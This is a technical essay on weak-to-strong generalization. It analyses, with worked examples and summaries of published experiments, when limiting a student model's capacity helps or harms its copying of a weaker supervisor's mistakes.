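Classifiers usually train with a logistic loss, for which there is no such simple fraction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the corresponding result by rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1. If $v_j$ is the student's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling, the penalty in terms of the original variances becomes

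$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The student uses $v^2/\lambda$ of its capacity to get an effect of size $v$ on its output from a direction with variance $\lambda$. In the earlier example, length shifted the activations ten times as far as correctness did, so the student needs 100 times as much capacity to get the same effect from correctness as from length.

The preference can remain without the penalty. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss moves towards the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights among those that separate the examples with a given margin. Holstege and colleagues show that this classifier minimises the same sum, $\sum_j v_j^2/\lambda_j$. Perfect separation is common when there are more activations than examples, so a probe trained on a few hundred labels may well favour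 high-variance directions even without a penalty.

One experiment used 1,000 training examples with a core feature, a spurious feature and many dimensions of noise. The core feature gave the right label. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature. With enough noise dimensions, the classifier could rely on the spurious feature for most examples and use the noise to memorise the exceptions. Its accuracy then fell sharply on new data in which the spurious feature was uninformative. Whitening, which gives all directions equal variance, removed the preference for the spurious feature. All the labels in this experiment were correct, whereas a fallible supervisor would get some wrong.

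### An error that varies continuously

The next two examples are hypothetical, and their figures come from the formulas above, not from an experiment.

Suppose $f$ is a score whose sign gives the right verdict, and the supervisor labels each input $f + 0.5e$, where $f$ and $e$ are independent standard Gaussians. The supervisor's verdict is right 85.2% of the time. The student's activations contain both $f$ and $e$, each along its own direction, with variances $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_e$. With a ridge penalty, its output is

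$$\frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda_f + \tau}\, f + 0.5\, \frac{\lambda_e}{\lambda_e + \tau}\, e$$

The student's accuracy depends only on the ratio $r$ of the coefficient on $e$ to the coefficient on $f$, and equals $1 - \arctan(r)/\pi$. For the supervisor, $r = 0.5$.

First suppose the error has the larger variance, with $\lambda_e = 9$ and $\lambda_f = 1$. At $\tau = 1$ the student outputs $0.5f + 0.45e$. It loses half of the concept but only a tenth of the error, so $r$ rises to 0.9 and the accuracy falls to 76.7%. If we swap the variances, the student outputs $0.9f + 0.25e$, and the accuracy rises to 91.4%.

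| Limit | Accuracy, error more prominent | Accuracy, concept more prominent | Supervisor's mistakes repeated, concept more prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.2% | 100% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 76.7% | 91.4% | 58% |
| $\tau = 10$ | 61.7% | 97.0% | 21% |
| $\tau \to \infty$ | 57.0% | 98.2% | 12% |
| 100 gradient steps of 0.01 | 78.7% | 90.2% | 66% |
| One gradient step | 57.0% | 98.2% | 12% |

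When the error is more prominent, the student repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes at every setting and also makes new ones, which increase as the limit tightens. When the concept is more prominent, the student makes no new mistakes, and a tighter limit removes more of the supervisor's. If the two variances were equal, the accuracy would stay at 85.2% whatever the penalty.

Checking the student against more of the supervisor's labels would not help choose $\tau$, because in both columns the student agrees with the supervisor most when there is no limit. Having no limit happens to be the right choice in the first column, but in the second it lowers accuracy by 13 points.

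A very large penalty shrinks all the outputs towards zero, which preserves their signs but makes them useless as estimates of $f$. The best penalty for yes-or-no verdicts may therefore be far too strong when the size of the student's scores matters.

### A cue that replaces the truth

In the second example, the true label $y$ and a cue $c$ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor gives $y$ on 70% of items and $c$ on the other 30%. The cue matches the true label half the time, so the supervisor's accuracy is 70% + 15% = 85%. The student's activations don't indicate which items the supervisor labeled with the cue.

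It can read both $y$ and $c$ perfectly, but the cue's direction has a variance of 9 and the concept's a variance of 1. Its output is

$$\frac{0.7}{1+\tau}\, y + \frac{0.3 \times 9}{9+\tau}\, c$$

With no penalty this is $0.7y + 0.3c$, which always has the same sign as $y$, so the student is 100% accurate. As the penalty grows, the coefficient on $y$ shrinks faster than the coefficient on $c$. They are equal when $0.7(9+\tau) = 2.7(1+\tau)$, which gives $\tau = 1.8$. Above that, the student follows the cue on every item and its accuracy is 50%.

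Early stopping produces the same switch. With steps of size 0.01, a student that stops within 55 steps follows the cue and is right half the time, while one that stops later is right every time. If we swap the variances, the student is 100% accurate for any penalty and any number of steps.

The earlier student followed length because it couldn't detect correctness well enough. This student detects correctness perfectly and follows the cue only because its capacity is limited.

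This time the supervisor's labels would help us choose the capacity limit. The student that follows the concept agrees with 85% of them and the one that follows the cue agrees with 65%, so we would loosen the limit if we checked the students against held-out labels.

### When shrinking the labels helps by itself

In both examples, the limit helps or harms by changing the balance between the concept and the error. It can also reduce squared error by shrinking the student's outputs when the labels are too large. Li and Cai describe a supervisor that outputs 2 when the right answer is 1, and a student whose penalty halves every output. The student outputs exactly 1 when trained on the supervisor's labels, but 0.5 when trained on true labels, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A PGR based on squared error would be 1.33, because training on true labels does not set an upper limit on how well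 a penalised student can perform.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed this effect for a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student from fresh inputs labelled by the supervisor. The inputs have the same variance in every direction, so the ridge penalty can't systematically favour the concept. They found that the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty was below its best value, so that it fitted some of the noise. This holds for any penalty on the student.

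They then gave the student a penalty that penalizes some directions more than others. When the penalty is small in the directions the concept uses, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible ordinary penalty. They suggest that such a penalty could represent better pretraining or a more suitable architecture. This result is a precise version of the hope that a restricted student will learn the concept and not the supervisor's errors.

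### The stopping window

Early stopping can reduce the student's squared error if the student learns the concept long before it learns the supervisor's error. In the Gaussian example, with a variance of 9 for the concept and 1 for the error, the student needs roughly 11 steps of size 0.01 to learn most of the concept and 100 to learn most of the error. Its squared error is lowest at step 28, at 0.020 compared with the supervisor's 0.25. With the variances swapped, its squared error stays above 0.25 and falls steadily towards it, so stopping early does not help.

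Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out such a window for two-layer neural networks. The first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the true answers as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

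The inputs are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the simplest targets in the analysis are *spherical harmonics*, which are polynomial patterns whose degree measures their complexity. The student takes time of order $d^{k+1}$ to learn patterns of degree $k$. A supervisor with $d^\alpha$ neurons can learn a target of degree $k$ if $k$ is below $\alpha$. Its risk is then of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$, and most of its error lies in patterns of degree near $\alpha$.

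Training can therefore stop after the student has learned the target, at around $d^{k+1}$, and before it learns the supervisor's errors, at around $d^{\alpha+1}$ (ignoring logarithmic factors). If training stops early enough in this window, the student's risk is of the order of the *square* of the supervisor's. For a target of degree 2, a supervisor with $d^3$ neurons and $d = 100$, the supervisor's risk is of order 1/100 and the student's is of order 1/10,000. Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor.

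Their results are for formulas that approximate the networks' errors, and the formulas closely matched simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions.

When the target mixes components of different degrees, the student has to use one stopping time for all of them. In one example, the target is mostly of degree 2 with a very small component of degree 4, and the supervisor has $d^5$ neurons, enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also started to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors. The supervisor's risk is of order $d^{-3}$, and the student's lowest possible risk is of order $d^{-5}$, which is larger than the square of the supervisor's risk, $d^{-6}$.

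The student does much worse if the supervisor can't learn one of the components. With $d^3$ neurons and a somewhat larger degree-4 component, the supervisor misses almost all of that component, which adds a risk of order $1/d$. Whenever the student stops training, it improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. We should expect this of a filter, which can only change the strength of what is already in the labels. A student that starts from zero has no other source for a part of the concept that is almost absent from them.

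The setting also favours the student, because the supervisor's only weakness is its limited width, so its mistakes are always more complicated than anything it has learned well. A person who judges answers by length makes much simpler mistakes. If the supervisor's error had degree 1 and the target had degree 2, the same time scales imply that the student would learn the error about $d$ times as fast as the target. There would then be no period in which the student had learned the target but not the error.

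### A limit as a prior

A ridge penalty has a standard Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the student believes, before seeing any labels, that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. It also believes that each label is the truth plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ labels, its most probable weights are those of a ridge student with

$$\tau = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}$$

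The prior doesn't change, but the equivalent penalty shrinks as labels accumulate. Let $\sigma^2/s^2 = 1{,}800$, and ignore the chance variation that comes with a small sample. The supervisors from the two examples would then produce these students:

| Labels | Equivalent $\tau$ | Accuracy, continuous error, concept more prominent | Accuracy, substituted cue, cue more prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
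| 180 | 10 | 97.0% | 50% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 91.4% | 100% |
| 18,000 | 0.1 | 86.3% | 100% |

In the third column, the prior favors the correct answer, and more labels gradually override it, lowering the student's accuracy towards the supervisor's 85.2%. In the last column, the prior favors the wrong answer, and more labels correct it. More data makes the student match the supervisor more closely, as far as the student's representation allows, which may make it more or less accurate than its prior.

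The student goes wrong in assuming that the noise is independent, because it then counts each repetition of a systematic error as further evidence.

A hard limit corresponds to a prior that gives zero probability to every function outside $S$, so more data cannot override it the way it can override a penalty. With unlimited labels, the student learns the function in $S$ closest to the supervisor's. Which function that is depends on whether $S$ contains the concept, the cue or both.

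With early stopping, adding labels may or may not loosen the limit on the student. If the student takes a fixed number of steps, each using the whole dataset, more labels leave the limit unchanged. But training often consists of one pass through the data, so more labels mean more steps and a looser limit. In that case, doubling the number of labels while keeping the other settings the same also weakens the regularisation, perhaps unintentionally.

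### When the whole network trains

These formulas apply to students whose features stay fixed. Fine-tuning usually changes the features as well, and several of the assumptions then fail.

The most obvious simplification is that each direction has a fixed variance. If a pattern helps predict the labels, training can strengthen the features that carry it, so a direction that is hard to use at first may become easy later. This could make either the concept or the cue easier to learn. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the features than when they trained only a linear probe, so a theory of frozen features may miss much of what matters.

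The students above also respond linearly to their labels, so we could follow the concept and the error separately. In a network that changes its own features, learning the concept can affect how it learns the error. Low-rank updates also break this linearity because their two matrices train together. Even a linear student breaks it if its developers use the labels to choose the penalty or the stopping time. Li and Cai's identities hold only for squared loss, and Li and Cai leave other losses as an open problem.

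The misfit theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can represent is convex. This is generally false for a network of limited size, because computing the average of two such networks' outputs may take a larger network. The student might then have to move further from the supervisor before it could get closer to the truth, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

Finally, the filters assume that training starts from an output of zero. A pretrained model may give sensible answers before it sees any of the supervisor's labels, and those answers can supply what the labels lack. Moniri and Hassani analyse a task with an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the supervisor and keeps what it already knows of the hard part. Oliveira and Paquette's student,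 which had no pretraining, couldn't recover what its supervisor had missed.

The linear results are still relevant to fine-tuning. Moniri and Hassani note that the features of large pretrained models often change little during fine-tuning, in which case the network behaves approximately like a linear student, with the eigenvalues of its neural tangent kernel taking the place of the variances. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the model, the task and the length of training, so the formulas can suggest the direction of a limit's effect on a fine-tuned model but can't guarantee it.

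## Experiments that change the form of the mistakes

In the example from Li and Cai, equally accurate supervisors produced very different students. We can look for the same effect in real models by fixing the number of wrong labels and changing which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family in an appendix to their 2023 paper.

In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, a small language model supplied the labels. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suspected that a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to imitate. They worried that people's mistakes might be easier, because a very capable model will probably be good at predicting what people would say. So they built supervisors that were easy to imitate.

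### Mistakes a probe can reproduce

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a frozen, mid-sized model. The task was to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question from the SciQ dataset was correct. The supervisor probe could use only the first $k$ activations, while the student probe could use all of them. They trained the supervisor on 10,000 examples with true labels, then used it to label the other 13,000 for the student. The student could reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to every activation after the first $k$.

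Burns and colleagues report that with $k$ between 10 and 1,000, the labels were between 57.6% and 84.5% accurate. The students were only slightly more accurate. They agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have been repeating its mistakes. Agreement was somewhat below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the probes had a light weight penalty.

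Next, they took the true labels and flipped some at random to match the same accuracies. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 activations, which was about 80% accurate. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's own accuracy before the flips, because the student averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

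We'd expect this from the split between errors that the student can represent and errors that it can't. The supervisor with $k$ activations makes only mistakes that the student can represent, so limiting the student's capacity removes none of them. With enough labels, a probe can represent almost none of the random flips. The number of labels needed depends heavily on their accuracy. For a linear student with squared loss, random flips multiply the signal in the labels by $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the labels' accuracy, and add noise with variance $1-(2a-1)^2$. To learn equally precise weights, the student needs about 38 times as many labels at 57.6% accuracy as at 84.5%.

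The student in this experiment had one of the tightest capacity limits in common use, and it still copied its supervisor. Supervisors that could use more of the activations were more accurate, so the later activations contained additional information about correctness. But the first $k$ activations already explained every label, so the student did not need the rest to fit the labels.

### Six ways to place the same number of mistakes

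Burns and colleagues then used fine-tuned language models to compare six sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from a real weak model. They made the other five by flipping enough true labels to match that model's error rate. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what a student needs to learn each pattern of errors.

| Which labels are wrong | What a student has to learn to copy them |
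|---|---|
| Those the weak model gets wrong | The weak model's particular confusions |
| A random selection | Nothing that carries over to new examples |
| Those with the longest prompts | To reverse its verdict when the prompt is long |
| Those with the shortest prompts | To reverse its verdict when the prompt is short |
| Those the ceiling model is least confident about | To reverse its verdict on borderline cases |
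| Those the ceiling model gets right most confidently | To reverse its verdict on the clearest cases |

PGR varied greatly between the patterns, even though their error rates were identical. Burns and colleagues also directly measured how much of the supervisor's error the student copied, by tracking how often the two agreed during training, separately for the right labels and the wrong ones. With the weak model's labels, the student often picked up the mistakes only late in training, as in the main experiments. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, it picked them up much faster. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training.

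The student does learn a mistake sooner when it follows a simple pattern, at least when the whole network trains. But we should be careful about applying this to graders who like long answers. Burns and colleagues reversed the label on long prompts, whereas those graders judge by length instead of correctness, and a linear student is much more likely to copy a length rule than a reversal. A tight limit on the student's capacity may therefore have helped with the longest-prompt pattern. The six patterns don't include a supervisor who marks long answers correct, which is the case where a limit is most likely to backfire.

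### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same text with "incorrect" in place of "correct", depending on the supervisor's label. The student could then match every label by reading one word.

Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The added word is about as predictive and as available as a cue can be. It is very easy to read and matches every label, while the concept matches only the labels the supervisor got right.

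Burns and colleagues ran the same test with their most successful method, the *auxiliary confidence loss*. Its PGR was around 0.8 on the original tasks, but averaged only 0.046 ± 0.108 when the answer was in the prompt. The method made a non-trivial improvement on several tasks, but the average is hard to distinguish from zero.

### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss is meant to let a student disagree with its supervisor, by adding the student's own current answers to its training targets. Let $f$ be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and $f_w$ the probability that the supervisor gives. Let $\hat f$ be the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The loss is

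$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

which is the same as training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Burns and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.75$ for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They set the threshold for rounding so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which assumes that we know the classes are balanced.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the supervisor gives it a probability of only 20%. The target then depends on what the student already answers:

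| $\alpha$ | Target if the student currently answers yes | Target if the student currently answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

With a large enough $\alpha$, a student that already has the right answer can keep it. But if the student has adopted the supervisor's mistake, the loss pushes it to be more confident in the mistake than the supervisor was.

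On ordinary weak-model labels, the loss worked very well for large students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and most of the drop in the student's agreement with the supervisor was on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the true labels better than the labels it was trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

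Other tests, on smaller models, have found modest effects. EleutherAI used $\alpha = 0.5$ for an 8-billion-parameter student, and the loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the result was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for students from the GPT-2 series with $\alpha = 0.2$. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 is weak, because when the student correctly answers "yes", the combined training target favors "yes" only if the supervisor gives it a probability above 37.5%.

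### Why it fails once the student has copied the rule

The loss has no information about which answers are true. It can only help the student keep an answer it already gives, so the student has to reach the right answer before it learns the supervisor's mistake. The schedule makes this harder when the mistake is easy to learn. Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, so the student starts out learning from the supervisor's labels alone. It probably takes very few training steps to learn to read a word at the end of the prompt. Once the student copies every label, $\hat f$ is the supervisor's label rounded to 0 or 1, and the extra term only reinforces the copying.

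Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analysed a close relative of this loss, which trains a linear classifier only on its own answers. A spurious feature is correlated with the labels in the classifier's original training data but unrelated to the right answer in the new, unlabelled data. They prove that self-training removes the spurious feature if the classifier starts out decently accurate and doesn't rely on that feature too much. They also give an example where the classifier starts out ignoring the real signal, and self-training *increases* the weight on the spurious feature because a larger weight makes every answer more confident.

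We can see the turning point in a small made-up case. Let the student's score be $ar + bc$, where $r$ is its reading of correctness, $c$ is the cue, each is +1 or −1 independently of the other, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ with neither weight negative. Chen and colleagues use the average of $e^{-|\text{score}|}$ as the loss, which here works out at

$$e^{-\max(a,b)}\cosh(\min(a,b))$$

This value is 0.62 when the two weights are equal and 0.37 when either one is zero, so training increases whichever weight is larger at the start and removes the other. With the graders who judge 40% of answers by length, a student that reads correctness with 90% accuracy starts with weights on correctness and length in the ratio 0.48 to 0.40, and self-training removes the weight on length. At 75% accuracy, the ratio is 0.30 to 0.40, and self-training removes the weight on correctness instead.

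The confidence loss doesn't push the student all the way to either the concept or the cue, because it keeps at least a quarter of the weight on the supervisor's labels. But it has the same weakness of amplifying whichever of the two is already ahead.

Some newer methods also depend on the mistakes being hard to predict. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes methods that Anthropic's Claude agents found. One, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's activations, judged partly by whether a probe can predict the label from those activations. This filter makes sense if wrong labels are harder to predict than right ones. For the SciQ supervisors, though, a probe could predict both equally easily, so the filter would have no basis for dropping the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues used labels from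 a small language model, as most of this research does.

### When the supervisor has seen too few exceptions

A supervisor may also make mistakes on one kind of input because it has seen few examples of it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study this with images in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The 240 of 4,795 training images (5%) that break this pattern form the *minority group*. A supervisor trained on this dataset may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

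Liu and colleagues vary two quantities separately. One is $\eta_\ell$, the minority share of the correctly labelled images that train the supervisor. The other is $\eta_u$, the minority share of the images that the supervisor then labels for the student. Their theory covers linear models with squared error. It is simplest when the student has plenty of labels and its features for telling the groups apart have nothing in common with the supervisor's. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

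$$\text{supervisor: } p + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 M \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 M$$

where $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data. The number $p$, which is at least 2, measures how much group information the supervisor mixes into its representation of the concept, and $M$ measures how far apart the groups lie in that representation.

If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student always does better than the supervisor. Otherwise its advantage shrinks with the square of the gap between $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$, and can vanish no matter how many labels the student gets. For example, with $p = 5$, $M = 100$, $\eta_t = 0.5$ and a supervisor trained on data with a 40% minority, the supervisor's error is 6. The student's error is 1 if its own data also have a 40% minority, 5 if they have 20%, and 10 if they have 10%.

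The student can't represent the features that make the supervisor's answers differ between groups, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the images it is given. That average is most accurate for the mixture the supervisor trained on.

This kind of mistake is less serious than judging by a cue. In the theory, the supervisor errs only because its data are limited and noisy. With unlimited data, it would learn the concept perfectly, whatever the minority share. Unlike graders who prefer long answers, it has no fixed habit for the student to copy.

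### Tests on images

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets. In Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, the background is the misleading cue. BFFHQ contains faces whose age and gender are correlated. They made the fourth, BG-COCO, by placing cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The original minority shares were between 0 and 5%, and the test sets were balanced. They formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained vision models. They froze all the models and trained only the final classification layer, so every student was in effect a linear probe.

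When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's advantage over the supervisor in average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, raising the share to 50% reduced that advantage in 32 of 40. The supervisor stayed the same within each comparison, so the student's own accuracy rose or fell with its advantage.

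The second result may look odd, because images that break the pattern would help a student separate the bird from its background if they were labelled correctly. But a biased supervisor is most likely to mislabel these images, and when it labels one by its background, it gives the student more evidence that the background determines the label. Unlike Burns and colleagues' experiments, this one doesn't hold the number of mistakes fixed. Changing the student's mix of images also changes how many of its labels are wrong, and the results don't separate the two effects.

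### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which doesn't require anyone to know which images belong to the minority. After the usual training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those, still with the supervisor's labels. They replace the cross-entropy with a *generalized cross-entropy*:

$$\frac{1 - P^{\,q}}{q}$$

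where $P$ is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, each example's influence on training is $P^q$ times what it would otherwise be. With $q = 0.7$, a label to which the student gives a probability of 10% has about a fifth of its usual influence, so labels that the student finds implausible matter less.

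They tried this in two situations: a biased supervisor with balanced data for the student, and a balanced supervisor with biased data for the student. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases. These are the mean improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, relative to its accuracy:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
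| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | no defined groups |

On Waterbirds, retraining improved average accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points more than the auxiliary confidence loss, which was tested with four values of $\alpha$.

With a biased supervisor, most of the benefit came from selecting examples. Using all the data instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct labels. Selecting them brings the student's data closer to the mixture the supervisor trained on, which should help, according to the theory.

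However, the selected examples are the ones where the cue and the concept agree, so they provide no evidence about which the student should use. In the earlier example, the supervisor substitutes a cue on 30% of items, and the unpenalised student outputs $0.7y + 0.3c$ and is always right. The student is most confident on the half of the items where $y$ and $c$ match, and all of those items are labelled correctly. Suppose we retrain the student from zero on that half, and the cue's direction has nine times the variance of the concept's. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit, which give $0.1y + 0.9c$. The student now follows the cue whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy on all items falls from 100% to 50%. If we swap the variances, retraining gives $0.9y + 0.1c$ and accuracy stays at 100%.

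Nothing this bad happened in the experiments, perhaps because the pretrained vision models represented the objects prominently enough or because the first round of training still had an influence. The three declines that did occur were all with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, where selection removes the most exceptions. Even when every label is correct, the remedy is safe only if the concept is at least as accessible as the cue.

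The remedy has two settings, the fraction of examples to keep and $q$. Liu and colleagues chose them by grid search, taking any validation images they needed from the balanced test set. Developers who have only the supervisor's labels would have to choose the settings some other way.

### Varying the limit as well

None of these studies varied both the pattern of mistakes and the tightness of the limit in the same experiment, as we'd want in order to find out when a limit stops a student from copying. The SciQ students all had the same light penalty, the experiment with six patterns fine-tuned its students but didn't compare different limits, and Liu and colleagues always trained a single layer. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA and stronger weight decay, but in separate trials of ways to improve on plain fine-tuning. They say such limits might matter more where the student can fit the supervisor's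 labels well.

Tighter limits on the student's capacity might change how much it copies the supervisor's mistakes, but the direction should depend on the pattern of the mistakes. If the wrong labels are on the longest prompts, a linear probe may keep the concept while full fine-tuning learns to reverse it. If the supervisor's answer is in the prompt, a tighter limit should make copying more likely, because reading one word takes much less capacity than judging a scientific claim. For the SciQ supervisors, a stronger penalty could help or harm, depending on whether the first $k$ activations vary more than the later ones that the student would need.

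Burns and colleagues acknowledge that using artificial mistakes is also a limitation. It is easy to invent patterns of mistakes from which students generalise well, such as random noise, but we need to know what pattern people's mistakes follow.

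## What restricted students have learned in practice

Burns and colleagues tried several of the usual limits on students that learned from a small model's labels, and none helped. Varying the rank of the LoRA update brought no improvement, and stronger weight decay and dropout made no significant difference. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, which should protect the pretrained features from early damage, did no better than plain fine-tuning. These tests were preliminary, and the researchers neither fully tuned each method nor reported figures.

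It's hard to know how tight these limits were. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains almost 17 million numbers, and a rank-1 update to it has only 8,192. But that is still twice as many as a linear probe has, and a large model contains dozens or hundreds of such matrices. Even at the lowest rank, the student may have had plenty of capacity to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

The linear probes limited the student even when the labels were correct. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. When a weaker model supplied the labels, probes followed much the same trends as fine-tuned students, but fine-tuning gave better results overall.

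Burns and colleagues also tried to disrupt the copying by adding random noise to the supervisor's labels. The students then reproduced those labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate, so reducing the copying did not help them learn more of the concept.

### Stopping at the right moment

Early stopping helped, but most of the possible benefit depended on information that the supervisor's labels don't contain. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tracked the student's true accuracy during training, and PGR was about 15 points higher at the best step than at the end. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels on held-out examples captured only about 5 of those points. On reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred, stopping at the best step added about 5 points.

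If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR would be 3 percentage points of accuracy. The true benefit is probably a little smaller, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

On reward modelling, the accuracy of much larger students eventually fell, and the fall began well before they had seen all the training data once. They can't have been memorising individual examples that early, so they were learning habits of the supervisor that carried over to new examples.

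With these supervisors, the student learned a good part of the concept before it learned the mistakes. Limiting a student is more likely to help when it learns in that order, so better tuning might have made weight decay or dropout useful. But the strength of a penalty, like a stopping time, is hard to choose using the supervisor's labels, because a student scores better on them by copying the mistakes. Anyone with enough true labels to make the choice could also consider training on them.

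### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, the opposite of what we would expect if spare capacity were what lets a student copy. The trend held even without early stopping, and for cross-entropy as well as accuracy.

On a yes-or-no task, a student that agrees with a wrong label gives the wrong answer, so a student that is better at the task will agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. A larger model has more capacity to learn those mistakes, but it also has better features for the concept.

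In chess puzzles, a student can disagree with the supervisor and still be wrong, because there are many wrong moves to choose from. Larger students again agreed less with the supervisor, but for a given supervisor, they recovered a smaller share of what they could have learned from true labels (PGR).

Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting a smaller model's errors when fine-tuning data are limited. If they are right, the main experiments are a poor test of whether limiting the student prevents copying, because the students had little tendency to copy.

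### Limits when imitation is easy

The students had difficulty imitating their supervisors, which is also why Burns and colleagues conjecture that weight decay and dropout could matter more where the student imitates well. These limits can only prevent copying that would otherwise happen.

How easily a student can imitate its supervisor doesn't determine whether limiting the student's capacity will help or harm. In the Gaussian example, two unrestricted students reproduced their supervisor perfectly, but adding the same ridge penalty to each had opposite effects. It improved accuracy when the concept had larger variance than the error and reduced it when the error had the larger variance.

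Limiting a student's capacity should help when the student imitates well because it has enough capacity and data to fit complicated mistakes. But some mistakes are so simple that almost any student could fit them, as when the supervisor's answer is in the prompt, and a limit should then harm the student's learning of the concept more than its copying of the mistakes. The conjecture therefore needs the further condition that the mistakes take more capacity to learn than the concept.

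### Two probes that learned from AlexNet

The clearest success for a restricted student came in an image experiment where the supervisor was AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.6%. Burns and colleagues trained two probes, each on a different model built with DINO, a method that trains vision models on images without labels. The probes learned from 40,000 images and were tested on another 10,000.

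| DINO model under the probe | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both probes clearly beat their supervisor. The stronger one gained more in accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap.

The SciQ students were also linear probes, but they hardly improved on their supervisors, whose mistakes they could represent exactly. AlexNet computes its own features from the pixels, so a weighted sum of DINO's activations probably can't reproduce many of AlexNet's mistakes.

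We can't tell how much of the gain came from the limit, because there was no fully fine-tuned DINO student to compare with. Training was also short, at 20 passes through the data for the ResNet and five for the ViT.

### EleutherAI's probes

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 informative datasets. EleutherAI trained the student only with LoRA at rank 8. The result is evidence that a rank-limited student can generalise well, but there were no runs at other ranks or with full fine-tuning to compare it with.

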